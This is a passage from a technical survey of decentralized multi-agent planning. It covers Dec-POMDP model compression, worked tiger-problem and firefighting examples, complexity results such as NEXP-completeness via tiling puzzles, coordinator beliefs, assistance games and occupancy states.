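Another option is to ignore distant dependencies. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011), in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, kept each house's term as small at every step as it is at the last one, arguing that influence fades with distance. Their method matched the optimal value in every case where they could compute it, which was only up to six steps with two agents and four steps with three. It handled 1,000 firefighters at horizons of two and three, but only 100 at a horizon of six, because the number of histories still multiplies with each step. The method gives no bound on how far a solution falls short of the optimum.

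*Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (Guestrin and Gordon, 2002) uses a similar approximation when the state is visible. Local planners each handle a few variables and exchange rewards and penalties until their plans stop changing, though the result need not be optimal. When the state is visible, the exact value function loses its local structure even sooner, because the best joint action can depend on every variable, so all the terms merge after one step of backward planning.

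### When agents cannot affect each other's states

The dependencies spread because one house affects the next. If the agents' parts of the world never touch, there is nothing to spread. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, define two conditions for this. In a problem with independent transitions, the state splits into one part per agent, and each part changes according to that agent's action alone:

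P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

In a problem with independent observations, each agent's observation likewise depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) gives the same product for any number of agents.

Goldman and Zilberstein's example is a pair of robots that try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other, and moves sometimes fail. On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions each, the pair has 10,000 states, and the joint transition table has 2.5 billion entries. Two tables of 50,000 entries, one per robot, contain the same information. The robots still need a joint plan because the reward depends on both positions. If the reward also split into one part per robot, the problem would become two separate MDPs.

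The policies shrink as well. Robot 1 learns nothing about robot 2 from its own route, so at step 8 it has the same belief about robot 2's position whichever route it took. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each robot therefore needs to know only its current position and the time. Over ten steps, a policy is a table of 1,000 actions instead of a tree with a branch for every possible route.

This changes how hard the problem is in the worst case. Finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and an optimal policy can take exponentially long to write down. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with three or more agents, the problem is just as hard when the agents' pooled observations reveal the whole state. If each agent also sees its own part of the state, and both independence conditions hold, a joint policy is a short table whose value a computer can check quickly. Garrido-Merchán (2026),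 in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists this case as NP-complete. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, but such problems are still far easier than NEXP-complete ones. Goldman and Zilberstein also solve some goal-oriented problems of this kind in polynomial time. In these problems, each action carries a penalty, and the agents earn a reward only if they finish in a joint goal state.

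The drop requires all of these conditions. If the agents' own states are partly hidden, or one agent's actions affect what another observes, Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that an agent needs its full sequence of observations again. In the robot example, a flashlight that one robot can switch on breaks the second condition because it changes what the other robot sees.

Network-distributed POMDPs (ND-POMDPs), which Nair, Varakantham, Tambe and Yokoo introduced in 2005, keep the independence but allow hidden states and many agents. The agents form a network, and the reward is a sum with one term for each group of neighbours. A typical problem is a row of sensors tracking a target that moves regardless of what they do. Two neighbouring sensors can locate the target only if both point at it. Ten sensors with three directions each have 59,049 joint actions, but for each position of the target,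 the reward needs nine entries for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, or 81 in all.

In an ND-POMDP, the value function stays local. Sensor 10 cannot affect sensors 1 and 2, so the value for that pair is the same at every step whatever sensor 10 does. A planner can improve sensor 5's policy knowing only the policies of sensors 4 and 6. This requires that no agent can change another's situation. An ND-POMDP can therefore describe sensors turning on the spot, but not two robots carrying a chair, or the firefighters. It also cannot describe the tiger problem, because either agent can reset the game for both.

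### When only numbers matter

Some problems have many agents who all affect the same thing, so a network or a factored table does not shrink the model enough. The model can still be compact if the agents are anonymous, meaning that swapping the actions of two agents changes no transition probability, observation probability or reward. It can then replace a joint action with a list of how many agents chose each action. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions but only 56 such lists. With 1,000 agents, there are about 10⁶⁰² joint actions and 168 million lists.

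The firefighting problem has a local version of this. House 3 changes in the same way whichever firefighter turns up, so its table needs only three counts (zero, one or two firefighters) instead of four joint actions. The table also needs to record only whether any neighbour is burning, not which one or how badly. Using both facts reduces it from 324 entries to 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54. Counting also shrinks the table for the house that 100 firefighters can reach, which needs 101 counts instead of 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions.

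*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) applies anonymity to a model of police at a protest. There are three sites, each with a protest of low, medium or high intensity, which makes 27 states. The police send two units of troops to the sites and receive noisy reports of the intensity. The protesters are either peaceful or disruptive and choose where to go. The model counts the two kinds separately because their effects differ. The change at a site depends only on who goes there, so the count for that site ignores protesters moving between the other two. With 500 protesters of each kind, this leaves 251,001 possible pairs of counts for a site.

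The new method works within the interactive POMDP framework, in which one agent plans against models of the others. With five protesters and a horizon of three steps, it took 18 seconds, compared with 2,480 for the ordinary method, and both found policies of the same value. With more than 1,000 protesters, the new method took 4.5 hours, and about seven hours for a horizon of four steps.

Sonu and colleagues' result is a policy for one agent, the police, and not a joint policy for 1,000 agents. They solved for the protesters' behaviour beforehand and represented it with small state machines. The method also treats each protester's behaviour as independent of the others' once the state is known, so it cannot model groups that coordinate in secret. The largest runs sampled the police's observations instead of covering them all, because anonymity does not limit the growth of histories.

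Mean-field models replace the counts with the share of a very large population in each state or taking each action. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) covers these models alongside methods based on networks. All of these methods shrink the model less when agents have distinct roles, because each role needs its own count. If every agent has a unique role, there are as many possible combinations of counts as joint actions.

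### Agents with different rewards

Factored tables work just as well when each agent has its own reward, because the transitions and observations do not depend on the rewards. But the planner now looks for an equilibrium, and it can use the structure to find which agents' decisions have to be worked out together.

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent a game as a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and rewards. Each decision and reward belongs to an agent, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. A planner can work out from the graph whether the best choice at one decision depends on the policy used at another. If these dependencies do not form a cycle, it can solve the decisions one at a time.

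If agent i loses points only for the fire in house i, a single step of the firefighting problem with four agents can be solved one agent at a time. Only agent 1 can reach house 1, so its best choice does not depend on anyone else, and it goes there. The fire in house 2 depends on agents 1 and 2, so once agent 1's choice is known, agent 2 has an ordinary one-agent decision and goes to house 2. Agents 3 and 4 follow in the same way. The planner makes eight comparisons instead of looking through 16 joint actions, and in the resulting equilibrium nobody goes to house 5.

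Now suppose that each agent loses points for both houses it can reach. Agent 1's best choice depends on whether agent 2 is going to house 2, and agent 2's best choice depends on both agent 1 and agent 3. These dependencies run both ways along the whole row, so all four decisions have to be solved together. Team problems have this structure by nature. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan note that converting their one-step team games into influence diagrams puts every decision in the same cycle, and solving in pieces becomes brute-force search. Over several steps, each decision also has arrows from everything the agent has seen and done, so even a small diagram can have enormous policies.

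Action-graph games use anonymity for agents with different interests. The nodes are actions, not agents. An arrow from one action to another means that the number of agents choosing the first affects the payoff of those choosing the second. Suppose 100 shopkeepers each choose one of ten sites along a street, and profits depend on the number of shops at the same site and at the sites next door. A full payoff table has 10¹⁰² entries, while the action graph needs about 1.4 million. A graph of which agent affects which would not make the table smaller here, because any shopkeeper might open next door to any other.

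The basic version covers a single round in which everyone knows the payoffs. Later versions add private information or repeated play, and Sonu and colleagues extended the idea to hidden states that change over time. None of these makes finding an equilibrium easy in general, but they greatly reduce the computation in each step of a method that checks what an agent would gain by switching actions.

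### Summarising the rest of the system

Locality does not last in the firefighting problem because events outside each house affect it. Influence-based abstraction summarizes these outside effects instead of modeling their causes in full, much as a waiter needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, give an exact method for doing this in factored POSGs. Given the other agents' policies, the method computes a summary of their effect on one agent's part of the problem, then builds a smaller model from that part and the summary. They prove that a best response in the small model is also a best response in the full one.

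In the row of five houses, agent 1's model can be reduced to houses 1 and 2. This smaller model contains everything that affects house 1. House 2 also depends on the level of house 3 and on where agent 2 goes, so the summary has to give the probabilities of both at each step. Suppose agent 2's policy starts at house 2 while agent 1 goes to house 1, and house 3 is initially burning with probability 2/3. If house 2 is at level 1 and house 1 is not burning, the fire in house 2 goes out with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.73. The smaller model uses this average instead of tracking house 3.

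An average is no longer enough for the next step. If the fire in house 2 did not go out, house 3 must have been burning, because a lone firefighter always succeeds when no neighbour is on fire. If it did go out, the probability that house 3 was burning falls to 0.55. The summary must therefore depend on the past levels of houses 1 and 2 and on agent 1's past actions. The local model stores this history in its state, so the state grows over time.

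After t steps, the local model has up to 9 × 18ᵗ states. The method of Nair and colleagues from the first section fixes the other agents' policies and tracks all five fire levels and the other three agents' observations, which gives 243 × 8ᵗ states. The local model is a twelfth the size of this alternative after one step, about the same size after four, and larger after five. With 100 firefighters, agent 1's local model stays the same size, while the alternative starts with 3¹⁰¹ states. The local model therefore suits an agent with a small neighbourhood in a big system, over a short horizon.

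In other problems the summary stays small. In the House Search example from 2019, robots look for an object such as a remote control in a house with several rooms, and when one finds it, all of them learn this at once. Suppose the object does not move, the robots move independently, and each robot's chance of spotting the object does not depend on the others. Then robot 1 only needs to know one thing about the others, which is the probability that one of them finds the object at each step, given the object's room and that nobody has found it yet. With ten rooms and 20 steps, that is 200 numbers, however many other robots there are.

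The summary is valid only for the policies that produced it, so a planner must recompute it whenever it changes the other agents' policies. Computing it exactly can require reasoning about the whole system. Some algorithms search over possible summaries instead of policies, which helps when many policies have the same effect on the neighbour.

Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, avoid the exact summary in another way. They divide a large team problem into small pieces and assume that the rest of the system affects each piece in the most helpful way possible. For firefighters, this means that neighbours help and no fire spreads in from outside. The best value of a piece under this assumption is at least its value under the best joint policy, so the sum over the pieces is an upper bound on the team's value, even though the true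 value function does not split. The gap between this bound and the value of a heuristic policy is the most that policy could be losing. For some problems with hundreds of agents, the gap was small enough to show that the policy was close to optimal.

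## Why joint policies are so hard to compute

The methods in the last section shrink the model, but most of them don't make the policies any smaller. The tiger problem has only two states, but its two agents have about 200 trillion joint policies over four steps.

### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy tree has one node for each sequence of observations the agent might have received before acting. There is one node at the first step, |O| at the second, |O|² at the third, and so on up to the horizon h. The total is

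1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ʰ⁻¹ = (|O|ʰ − 1) / (|O| − 1).

The designer can put any of |A| actions at each node, so an agent has

|A|^((|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1))

deterministic policies. For n agents with the same numbers of actions and observations, the exponent is n times as large. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, give the same formula for one agent, but their printed formula for joint policies multiplies only part of the exponent by n.

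With three actions and two observations, the tiger problem gives:

| Horizon | Nodes per tree | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

Each extra step squares the number of policies per agent and then triples it. A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies a second would need about 57 hours for horizon four and 12 trillion years for horizon five. The number of states affects only the time needed to evaluate each joint policy.

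A planner for a team can ignore randomised policies. If an agent draws its policy tree at random while its partners' policies stay fixed, its expected reward is an average over the trees, so at least one tree does as well as the average. The planner can replace each agent's random draw with such a tree, one agent at a time, and end up with a deterministic joint policy that is no worse. As Oliehoek and colleagues explained in 2008, the planner can also leave each agent's own past actions out of its history. Over three steps, an agent in the tiger problem has 43 possible histories of actions and observations, which would allow 3.3 × 10²⁰ deterministic policies. Most of these differ only in what they prescribe after actions the agent would never have taken, and 2,187 distinct behaviours remain.

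The growth with the number of agents is easier to avoid than the growth with the horizon. Karabulut and Braun consider twelve interchangeable agents with two actions and two observations each. At horizon two, each agent has eight policies, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint policies. Because the agents are interchangeable, a planner only needs to know how many follow each policy, and there are 50,388 ways to divide twelve agents among eight policies. Earlier work counted actions and observations instead, which made the model smaller but the set of policies larger, because each policy had to respond to every possible count of observations. Even when policies are counted, the number of ways to divide the agents still grows quickly with the horizon. At horizon three, each agent has 128 policies, and there are 6.7 × 10¹⁶ ways to divide the agents among them.

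### The price of not communicating

At horizon two, the tiger problem has few enough joint policies to check by hand. Unless both agents listen at the first step, they lose at least 15 on average and the sounds that follow give them no information, so their total is at most −17. The remaining plans start with both agents listening. Each agent then has nine possible rules for the second step, which makes 81 pairs.

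The table gives the expected reward for two of these pairs and for a team that can compare sounds before the second step. "Opens on its own sound" means each agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard.

| What the agents heard | Probability | Both listen again | Each opens on its own sound | The agents share sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the correct side | 0.7225 | 0.7225 × (−2) = −1.445 | 0.7225 × 20 = 14.45 | 0.7225 × 20 = 14.45 |
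| Both the wrong side | 0.0225 | 0.0225 × (−2) = −0.045 | 0.0225 × (−50) = −1.125 | 0.0225 × (−50) = −1.125 |
| Different sides | 0.255 | 0.255 × (−2) = −0.51 | 0.255 × (−100) = −25.5 | 0.255 × (−2) = −0.51 |
| First round of listening | | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | | **−4** | **−14.175** | **10.815** |

If the agents hear different sounds and share them, each door is again as likely as the other to be the safe one. Listening then loses 2, while opening the same door would lose 15 on average, so the team listens.

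Of the 81 pairs, listening again is the best. In the next best pair, worth −6.75, one agent listens twice and the other opens a door only if it heard the tiger on one particular side. Without communication, the best value the team can get is therefore 10.815 + 4 = 14.815 lower. The last two columns of the table differ only in the row where the agents heard different sides, and an agent that cannot communicate does not know whether they did.

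The team that shares sounds has more policies to choose from but an easier problem. It can pick any of nine joint actions at the start and after each of the four pairs of sounds, which makes 9⁵ = 59,049 policies, compared with 729 without communication. Once the first joint action is fixed, the planner can treat each pair of sounds separately and compare nine joint actions for each, or 36 in all. Without communication, agent 1's action after hearing "left" must be the same whether its partner heard "left" or "right", so the planner cannot settle one case without affecting another. The number of policies makes brute force slow, and this coupling prevents the planner from using the usual shortcut of solving each case separately.

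### Complexity classes

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. It works with yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem becomes "Is there a joint policy worth at least K?" Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. In the table, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the description's length.

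| Class | What it contains | Finite-horizon example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | MDP |
| NP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Team whose agents react only to their latest observation |
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes | POMDP |
| NEXP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long | Dec-POMDP with two or more agents |
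| NEXP with an NP oracle | As NEXP, but the computer can also get instant answers to questions in NP | Two competing teams of two or more agents |

Each example is complete for its class, which means that it belongs to the class and that an efficient procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast algorithm for the example would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

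A POMDP can need a policy tree of exponential size, but a planner does not have to store the whole tree. It can follow one history to the end, work out the best action and its value, discard the details and move on to the next. This works because the best choice after one history does not depend on the choices after others. The same separation helped the team that shared its sounds. In a Dec-POMDP, the planner cannot separate the histories, and no known method avoids exponential memory in general.

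Most researchers believe that solving POMDPs takes more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Solving Dec-POMDPs provably takes more than polynomial time, because P and NEXP are known to be different. Researchers also believe that some problems in NEXP can't be solved in exponential time. If so, some Dec-POMDPs need more than exponential time. The exact methods known today take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

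### A tiling puzzle in disguise

Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete by translating a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle consists of a board size n, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. The question is whether an unlimited supply of these tiles can fill an n × n board according to the rules, with a given type in the top-left corner. Because n is written in binary, a short description can define a very large board. For example, 2²⁰ has only 21 binary digits, but a board with n = 2²⁰ has about a trillion squares.

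In the game for this board, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals them one bit at a time over 80 steps. Agent 1 sees the 40 bits that identify the first square, and agent 2 sees the 40 bits that identify the second. Each agent then names a tile type for its own square. The team receives 0 if its answers pass every check that applies, and −1 otherwise:

- If the squares are the same, the tile types must be the same.
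- If the first square is the top-left corner, agent 1 must name the required type.
- If the first square is directly to the left of the second, the types must satisfy the side-by-side rule.
- If the first square is directly above the second, they must satisfy the rule for vertical neighbours.

The state holds only a few small counters, which update with each bit and end up showing which checks apply. Recording the two squares would take about 10²⁴ states. Each agent still knows its own square, because its policy can depend on everything it has seen.

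If a correct tiling exists, both agents can follow it and always receive 0. Conversely, a joint policy with an expected reward of 0 must pass the checks for every pair of squares, since each pair has some chance of coming up. Neither agent knows which square its partner has, so its answer can depend only on its own square, and its policy amounts to a tiling of the whole board. The first check forces both agents to use the same tiling, and the others force that tiling to obey the rules. A solver for small games with 80 steps would therefore solve tiling puzzles with a trillion squares.

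Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXP by noting that a computer can write out a proposed joint policy and calculate its value in exponential time.

The proof depends on each agent knowing only one square. An agent who saw both could pick two compatible tiles without having a tiling. The same gap in knowledge lowers the team's reward by 25.5 in the tiger table.

In the 2000 game, part of the state is hidden from both agents. Bernstein and colleagues strengthened the result in 2002 by showing that the problem is just as hard for two agents whose pooled observations reveal the whole state. Their earlier proof for this case needed a third agent. In the new game, the agents name their tiles and then repeat their squares back bit by bit. The environment computes how the squares are related only after the agents have done this. It stores one bit of each square and penalises an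 agent that repeats that bit wrongly. Neither agent knows which of its own bits the environment will check, so any false answer risks a penalty and makes the expected reward negative.

### Approximate solutions

The tiling game does not by itself show that approximate solutions are hard to find, because a tiling of the trillion-square board that fails for a single pair of squares loses only about 10⁻²⁴ on average. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2⁸⁰, which takes only 81 binary digits to write, makes every faulty plan lose at least 1 on average. A solver that could always find the best value to within 0.4 would then also solve the puzzle.

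Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein gave a more general argument in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003). They modelled the agents as provers in a multi-prover interactive protocol, where a verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to each other. Complexity theorists had already shown that such protocols can settle any problem in NEXP while catching a false claim at least half the time, so the gap in success rate between true and false claims need not be tiny. Rabinovich and colleagues concluded that approximation does not lower the complexity of coordination.

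Oliehoek and colleagues conclude that if exponential time is not enough for every problem in NEXP, no method that always finishes in exponential time can guarantee a given maximum error on every Dec-POMDP. A fast method may still find excellent policies, and bounds can sometimes show that its policies for a particular problem are close to optimal, as they did for the firefighting teams in the last section.

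### Two competing teams

In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk study games with two teams of equal size. They ask whether the first team has a deterministic joint policy that gives every member a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. If each team has at least two members, the problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle.

The oracle is needed because the first team's policy has to be tested against every possible reply. A computer can write out a proposed policy for the first team and build it into a new game in which only the second team makes choices. Each state of the new game contains the full history, so the second team no longer needs a memory, but the game is exponentially larger than the original. The oracle then decides whether the second team has a reply that makes the first team's policy fail, which is an NP question about the larger game.

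Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove hardness by extending the tiling puzzle. The first team needs a correct tiling whose last row cannot be the first row of any correct tiling. The second team tries to produce a correct tiling that starts with that row. As before, each team needs two members because a single agent who received both questions could fake a tiling.

This leaves open what happens when a team has one member. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, avoids the difficulty by changing what the first team's plan must achieve. The plan must be able to earn a positive reward, and must earn one whenever the opponents do, so opponents' plans that sabotage both sides no longer count against it. The problem is then complete for the same class at any team size, including one against one. In the proof, the two opponents check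 each other's tiles. Both gain a point if the tiles are compatible and lose one if they are not, so an opponent who wants a positive reward has to answer from a correct tiling.

Allen could not settle the original question for one player against one or against many. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives a polynomial-memory algorithm for a related problem, in which a single agent's opponent moves only once, by choosing which of several POMDPs the agent will face. According to the paper, the exact complexity is open if the opponent acts at every step.

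These results concern deterministic policies. If players can randomise, a two-player zero-sum game can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its game tree, but that tree can be exponentially larger than the model. If the agents' interests are neither shared nor opposed, the usual aim is a Nash equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-hard even in one-step games, so researchers do not expect a fast general method.

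### Games with no fixed end

If a game can go on forever, finding the exact optimum is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every problem, however long it runs. This is true even with one agent, so it also holds for several agents, whether they cooperate or compete.

Discounting makes approximation possible. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that finds a solution within any chosen error of the optimum in finite time and memory. The tiger problem shows why a finite search is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, a team that received the maximum reward of 20 at every step would earn 200 in total, and a team that always listened would earn −20. If a team follows an optimal policy for 52 steps and then listens forever, it loses at most 0.9⁵² × 220 ≈ 0.92. A planner that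 accepts an error of 1 therefore only has to consider the first 52 steps. Searching every policy is still impractical, because the number of policies per agent over 52 steps has about two quadrillion digits.

Approximation is not always possible without discounting. Garrido-Merchán notes that even approximate solutions are undecidable under some undiscounted criteria, including average reward per step.

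### Applying the results to a particular problem

The NEXP-completeness result assumes that the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The hardness proof does not need this assumption, because longer horizons can only make the problem harder. But without some limit on the horizon, the proof that the problem belongs to NEXP fails. A horizon of one million takes only seven digits to write, but a policy tree with a million levels is far too large to write out in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues left the exact complexity for arbitrary horizons open in 2002. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, and later Allen, set the horizon equal to the length of the model's description. Taken literally, requiring the horizon to be smaller than the number of states would allow the tiger problem only one step, though adding unreachable states would get around this.

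The results also assume that the model is given as full tables. Tables for ten firefighters have more than 10¹³ entries, so even an algorithm polynomial in the size of the tables would be impractical. Goldsmith and Mundhenk warn that a shorter description may raise the complexity, because the same work is then larger relative to the input. Writing a model in factored form can therefore move the problem into a harder complexity class without changing the game. Extra conditions, however, can make the problem easier, as they do for the robots in the last section, which cannot affect each other's states.

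The complexity also depends on whether agents have memory. If they react only to their latest observation, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the problem is NP-complete for both a single agent and a team, so decentralisation no longer moves it into a harder class. However, agents without memory may perform worse, as they would in the three-step tiger problem.

A hardness result describes how difficulty grows in the worst case across a family of problems. It does not apply to a single problem of fixed size, which takes a fixed amount of computation, and it does not show that typical problems are as hard as the tiling game. In practice, many are much easier. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* reports a method that solved a version of the tiger problem in 72 seconds, compared with several hours for earlier algorithms. The method describes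 policies by the histories they allow instead of listing trees, and there are far fewer histories than trees. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) counts 18 complete histories per agent at horizon two. Counting the same way gives 648 at horizon four, compared with 14 million trees.

Oliehoek and colleagues likewise solved many test problems at much longer horizons than the worst case suggests. Their exact solutions also showed that one standard benchmark, in which agents share a communication channel, has properties that make it much easier to solve than its size implies.

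These results are a reason not to look for a method that is fast and optimal on every problem. They also imply, as Garrido-Merchán points out, that no efficient procedure can turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of similar size unless PSPACE and NEXP are the same class, which almost nobody believes. The remaining options are to try an exact solver, look for special structure, or use an approximate method and bound its error. The bound has to be tight to be useful. In the two-step tiger problem, for example, assuming free communication gives an upper bound of 10.8, but the true optimum is −4. Judged by that bound, even the best plan would look nearly 15 points short of optimal.

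## Summarising what each agent has seen

An agent that listens ten times in the tiger problem may have heard any of 1,024 sequences of sounds, and a rule for its next move has to name an action for each one. In a POMDP, a belief about the tiger could replace these histories, but here the summary also has to cover what the partner has heard. Coordinator beliefs, occupancy states and merged histories keep everything a planner needs to find the best joint policy. Finite windows and other fixed memories discard information and can make the policy worse.

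### A coordinator who sees what everyone sees

Suppose the agents in the tiger problem have a slow radio, so that each learns one step late what its partner heard and did. When they choose their actions, they share all their information except the latest sounds. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, plan for teams like this by imagining a coordinator who sees only the common information. Because the actions should depend on sounds the coordinator hasn't heard, it gives each agent a rule, or *prescription*, that turns private information into an action, such as "if you heard left, open the right door; otherwise, listen". As in the two-step problem, two possible sounds and three actions give 3² = 9 rules per agent and 81 pairs of rules, compared with nine joint actions.

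The coordinator is a single decision-maker, and its problem is a POMDP:

- The hidden state is the state of the world together with every agent's private information.
- An action is one rule for each agent.
- An observation is whatever the agents have just added to the common information.
- The reward is the team's reward for the actions that the rules produce.

The hidden state and the rules determine the agents' actions, and so the odds of the next hidden state and of what the agents share next. Nothing earlier matters. The coordinator can therefore replace the common information C at step t with a belief

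Π(x, m) = P(state is x, private information is m | C).

If V(Π) is the best expected reward from this step on, then

V(Π) = max over rules γ of E[reward + V′(Π′)],

where V′ is the same function for the next step and Π′ is the belief after the agents share their new information.

The team can act without a real coordinator, because every agent sees what the coordinator would see and so can work out the coordinator's choice and apply its own rule. Conversely, a planner can split any joint policy into sets of rules, one set for each possible content of the common information. The coordinator's problem and the team's problem therefore have the same best value.

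Over three steps, the best plan for the tiger team with the slow radio is to listen twice and then act on the first pair of sounds. If those sounds match, which has probability 0.745, the tiger is behind the indicated door with probability 0.97. The best of the 81 pairs of rules then has both agents open the other door, whatever they heard last, for an average reward of 17.9. An agent whose latest sound contradicts the first two still gives the indicated door a probability of 0.85, and the penalty for acting differently from its partner would be too large. If the first sounds differ, both agents listen again. The plan is worth −4 + 0.745 × 17.9 − 0.255 × 2 ≈ 8.8, compared with 5.19 for a team without a radio.

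Planning is easier because the coordinator can consider each possible value of the common information separately. In the smallest example from Nayyar and colleagues, two agents both see a shared bit, and each also sees a private bit before choosing between two actions. Each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies, so a brute-force search compares 256 pairs. The coordinator compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all.

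The agents can also forget the common information, as long as they keep the belief Π and their private information. Improving one agent's policy at a time can't prove this, because if agent 2 uses all the common information, agent 1 may need all of it to predict agent 2. The common information becomes unnecessary only when both agents switch to the belief together.

The method takes a lot of computation when agents have a lot of private information, because the number of rules per agent is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of things the agent might privately know. Garrido-Merchán counts 65,536 rules per agent for three agents with four actions and eight private signals, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations at a single step. Without a radio, the tiger team has 6,561 pairs of rules at the third step and 43 million at the fourth, but with the slow radio it has 81 at every step after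 the first.

The coordinator therefore suits teams that share most of what they learn. Nayyar and colleagues cover agents that share everything after a fixed delay, agents that share at regular intervals, and agents that see each other's actions but not each other's observations. The delay can also differ between agents. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) shows that a problem that doesn't fit at first may fit once the agents drop data they don't need.

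### A robot unsure of a person's goal

In an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the coordinator's hidden state stays small in this model. Both players see the world and each other's actions, so the only private information is the person's goal, which doesn't grow over time. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would include every agent's history.

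Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cooking example. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or nothing. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Both players get a reward of 1 if they make the meal the person wants, and 0 otherwise. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each meal the person might want. The coordinator therefore has 4² × 4 = 64 choices per step with two possible meals, and more than four million with ten.

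Malik and colleagues remove the person's rules from this count. Their planner considers a complete plan for the robot, including its reply to everything the person might do. The person knows the goal and sees the kitchen, so the planner can work out her best action against that plan separately for each goal. The value of the robot's plan in state s, which includes the goal, is

α(s) = R(s) + γ max over h of Σ P(s′ | s, h, r) α_h(s′),

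where h is the person's action, r is the robot's, and α_h is the value of the rest of the robot's plan after the person does h. The sum runs over next states s′. The planner now chooses only among the robot's four actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. The work for one planning step falls by a factor of 4² = 16 with two meals, and by about a million with ten.

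Suppose the robot prepares meat first and then adds another unit of whatever the person prepared first, either bread or tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread, and the robot's second unit completes it. Soup also needs bread, but if she started with it, the robot would add more and spoil the soup. So she starts with tomatoes, the robot adds the rest, and she finishes with the bread. Her first action shows the robot which meal she wants. In larger problems, Malik and colleagues found that the person sometimes takes an action that is worse in itself because it gives the robot more information.

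The same method can handle a person who makes mistakes if the planner replaces the maximum with a model of how likely she is to choose each action given its value. However, the shortcut needs one player who knows everything. In the tiger problem, neither agent knows what the other heard, so the planner can't work out an agent's best action state by state.

### Public beliefs when rewards differ

When agents have different rewards, each needs its own coordinator, and the coordinators play a game in which they all see the same information. In games with public moves, such as poker, researchers call the shared summary a *public belief state*. It consists of the public history and, for each player, a probability distribution over what that player might privately know.

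In Garrido-Merchán's Kuhn poker example, the first player always checks with a jack or a queen and checks two times out of three with a king. After a check, an onlooker who sees no cards gives probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 to the first player holding the jack, queen and king. The second player also sees her own card, so if she holds the queen, she gives the jack 0.6 and the king 0.4. Garrido-Merchán calls the onlooker's probabilities the second player's belief, but they don't take her own card into account.

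If the first player checked with every card, a check would leave the onlooker's probabilities at one third each. The belief therefore depends on the players' strategies, which teammates can agree on but opponents cannot. The section on zero-sum games explains how this can mislead a planner. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) assumes that the common information gives the same belief whatever strategies the players use. That assumption holds for the tiger problem with the slow radio, where only the latest sounds are private and their odds depend on actions that everyone knows. It fails in poker, where the cards stay private while the players bet.

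### Occupancy states

Without a radio, the tiger team has no common information beyond the model and the plan, so the coordinator learns nothing as the game goes on. Its belief is then the occupancy state. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, define it as

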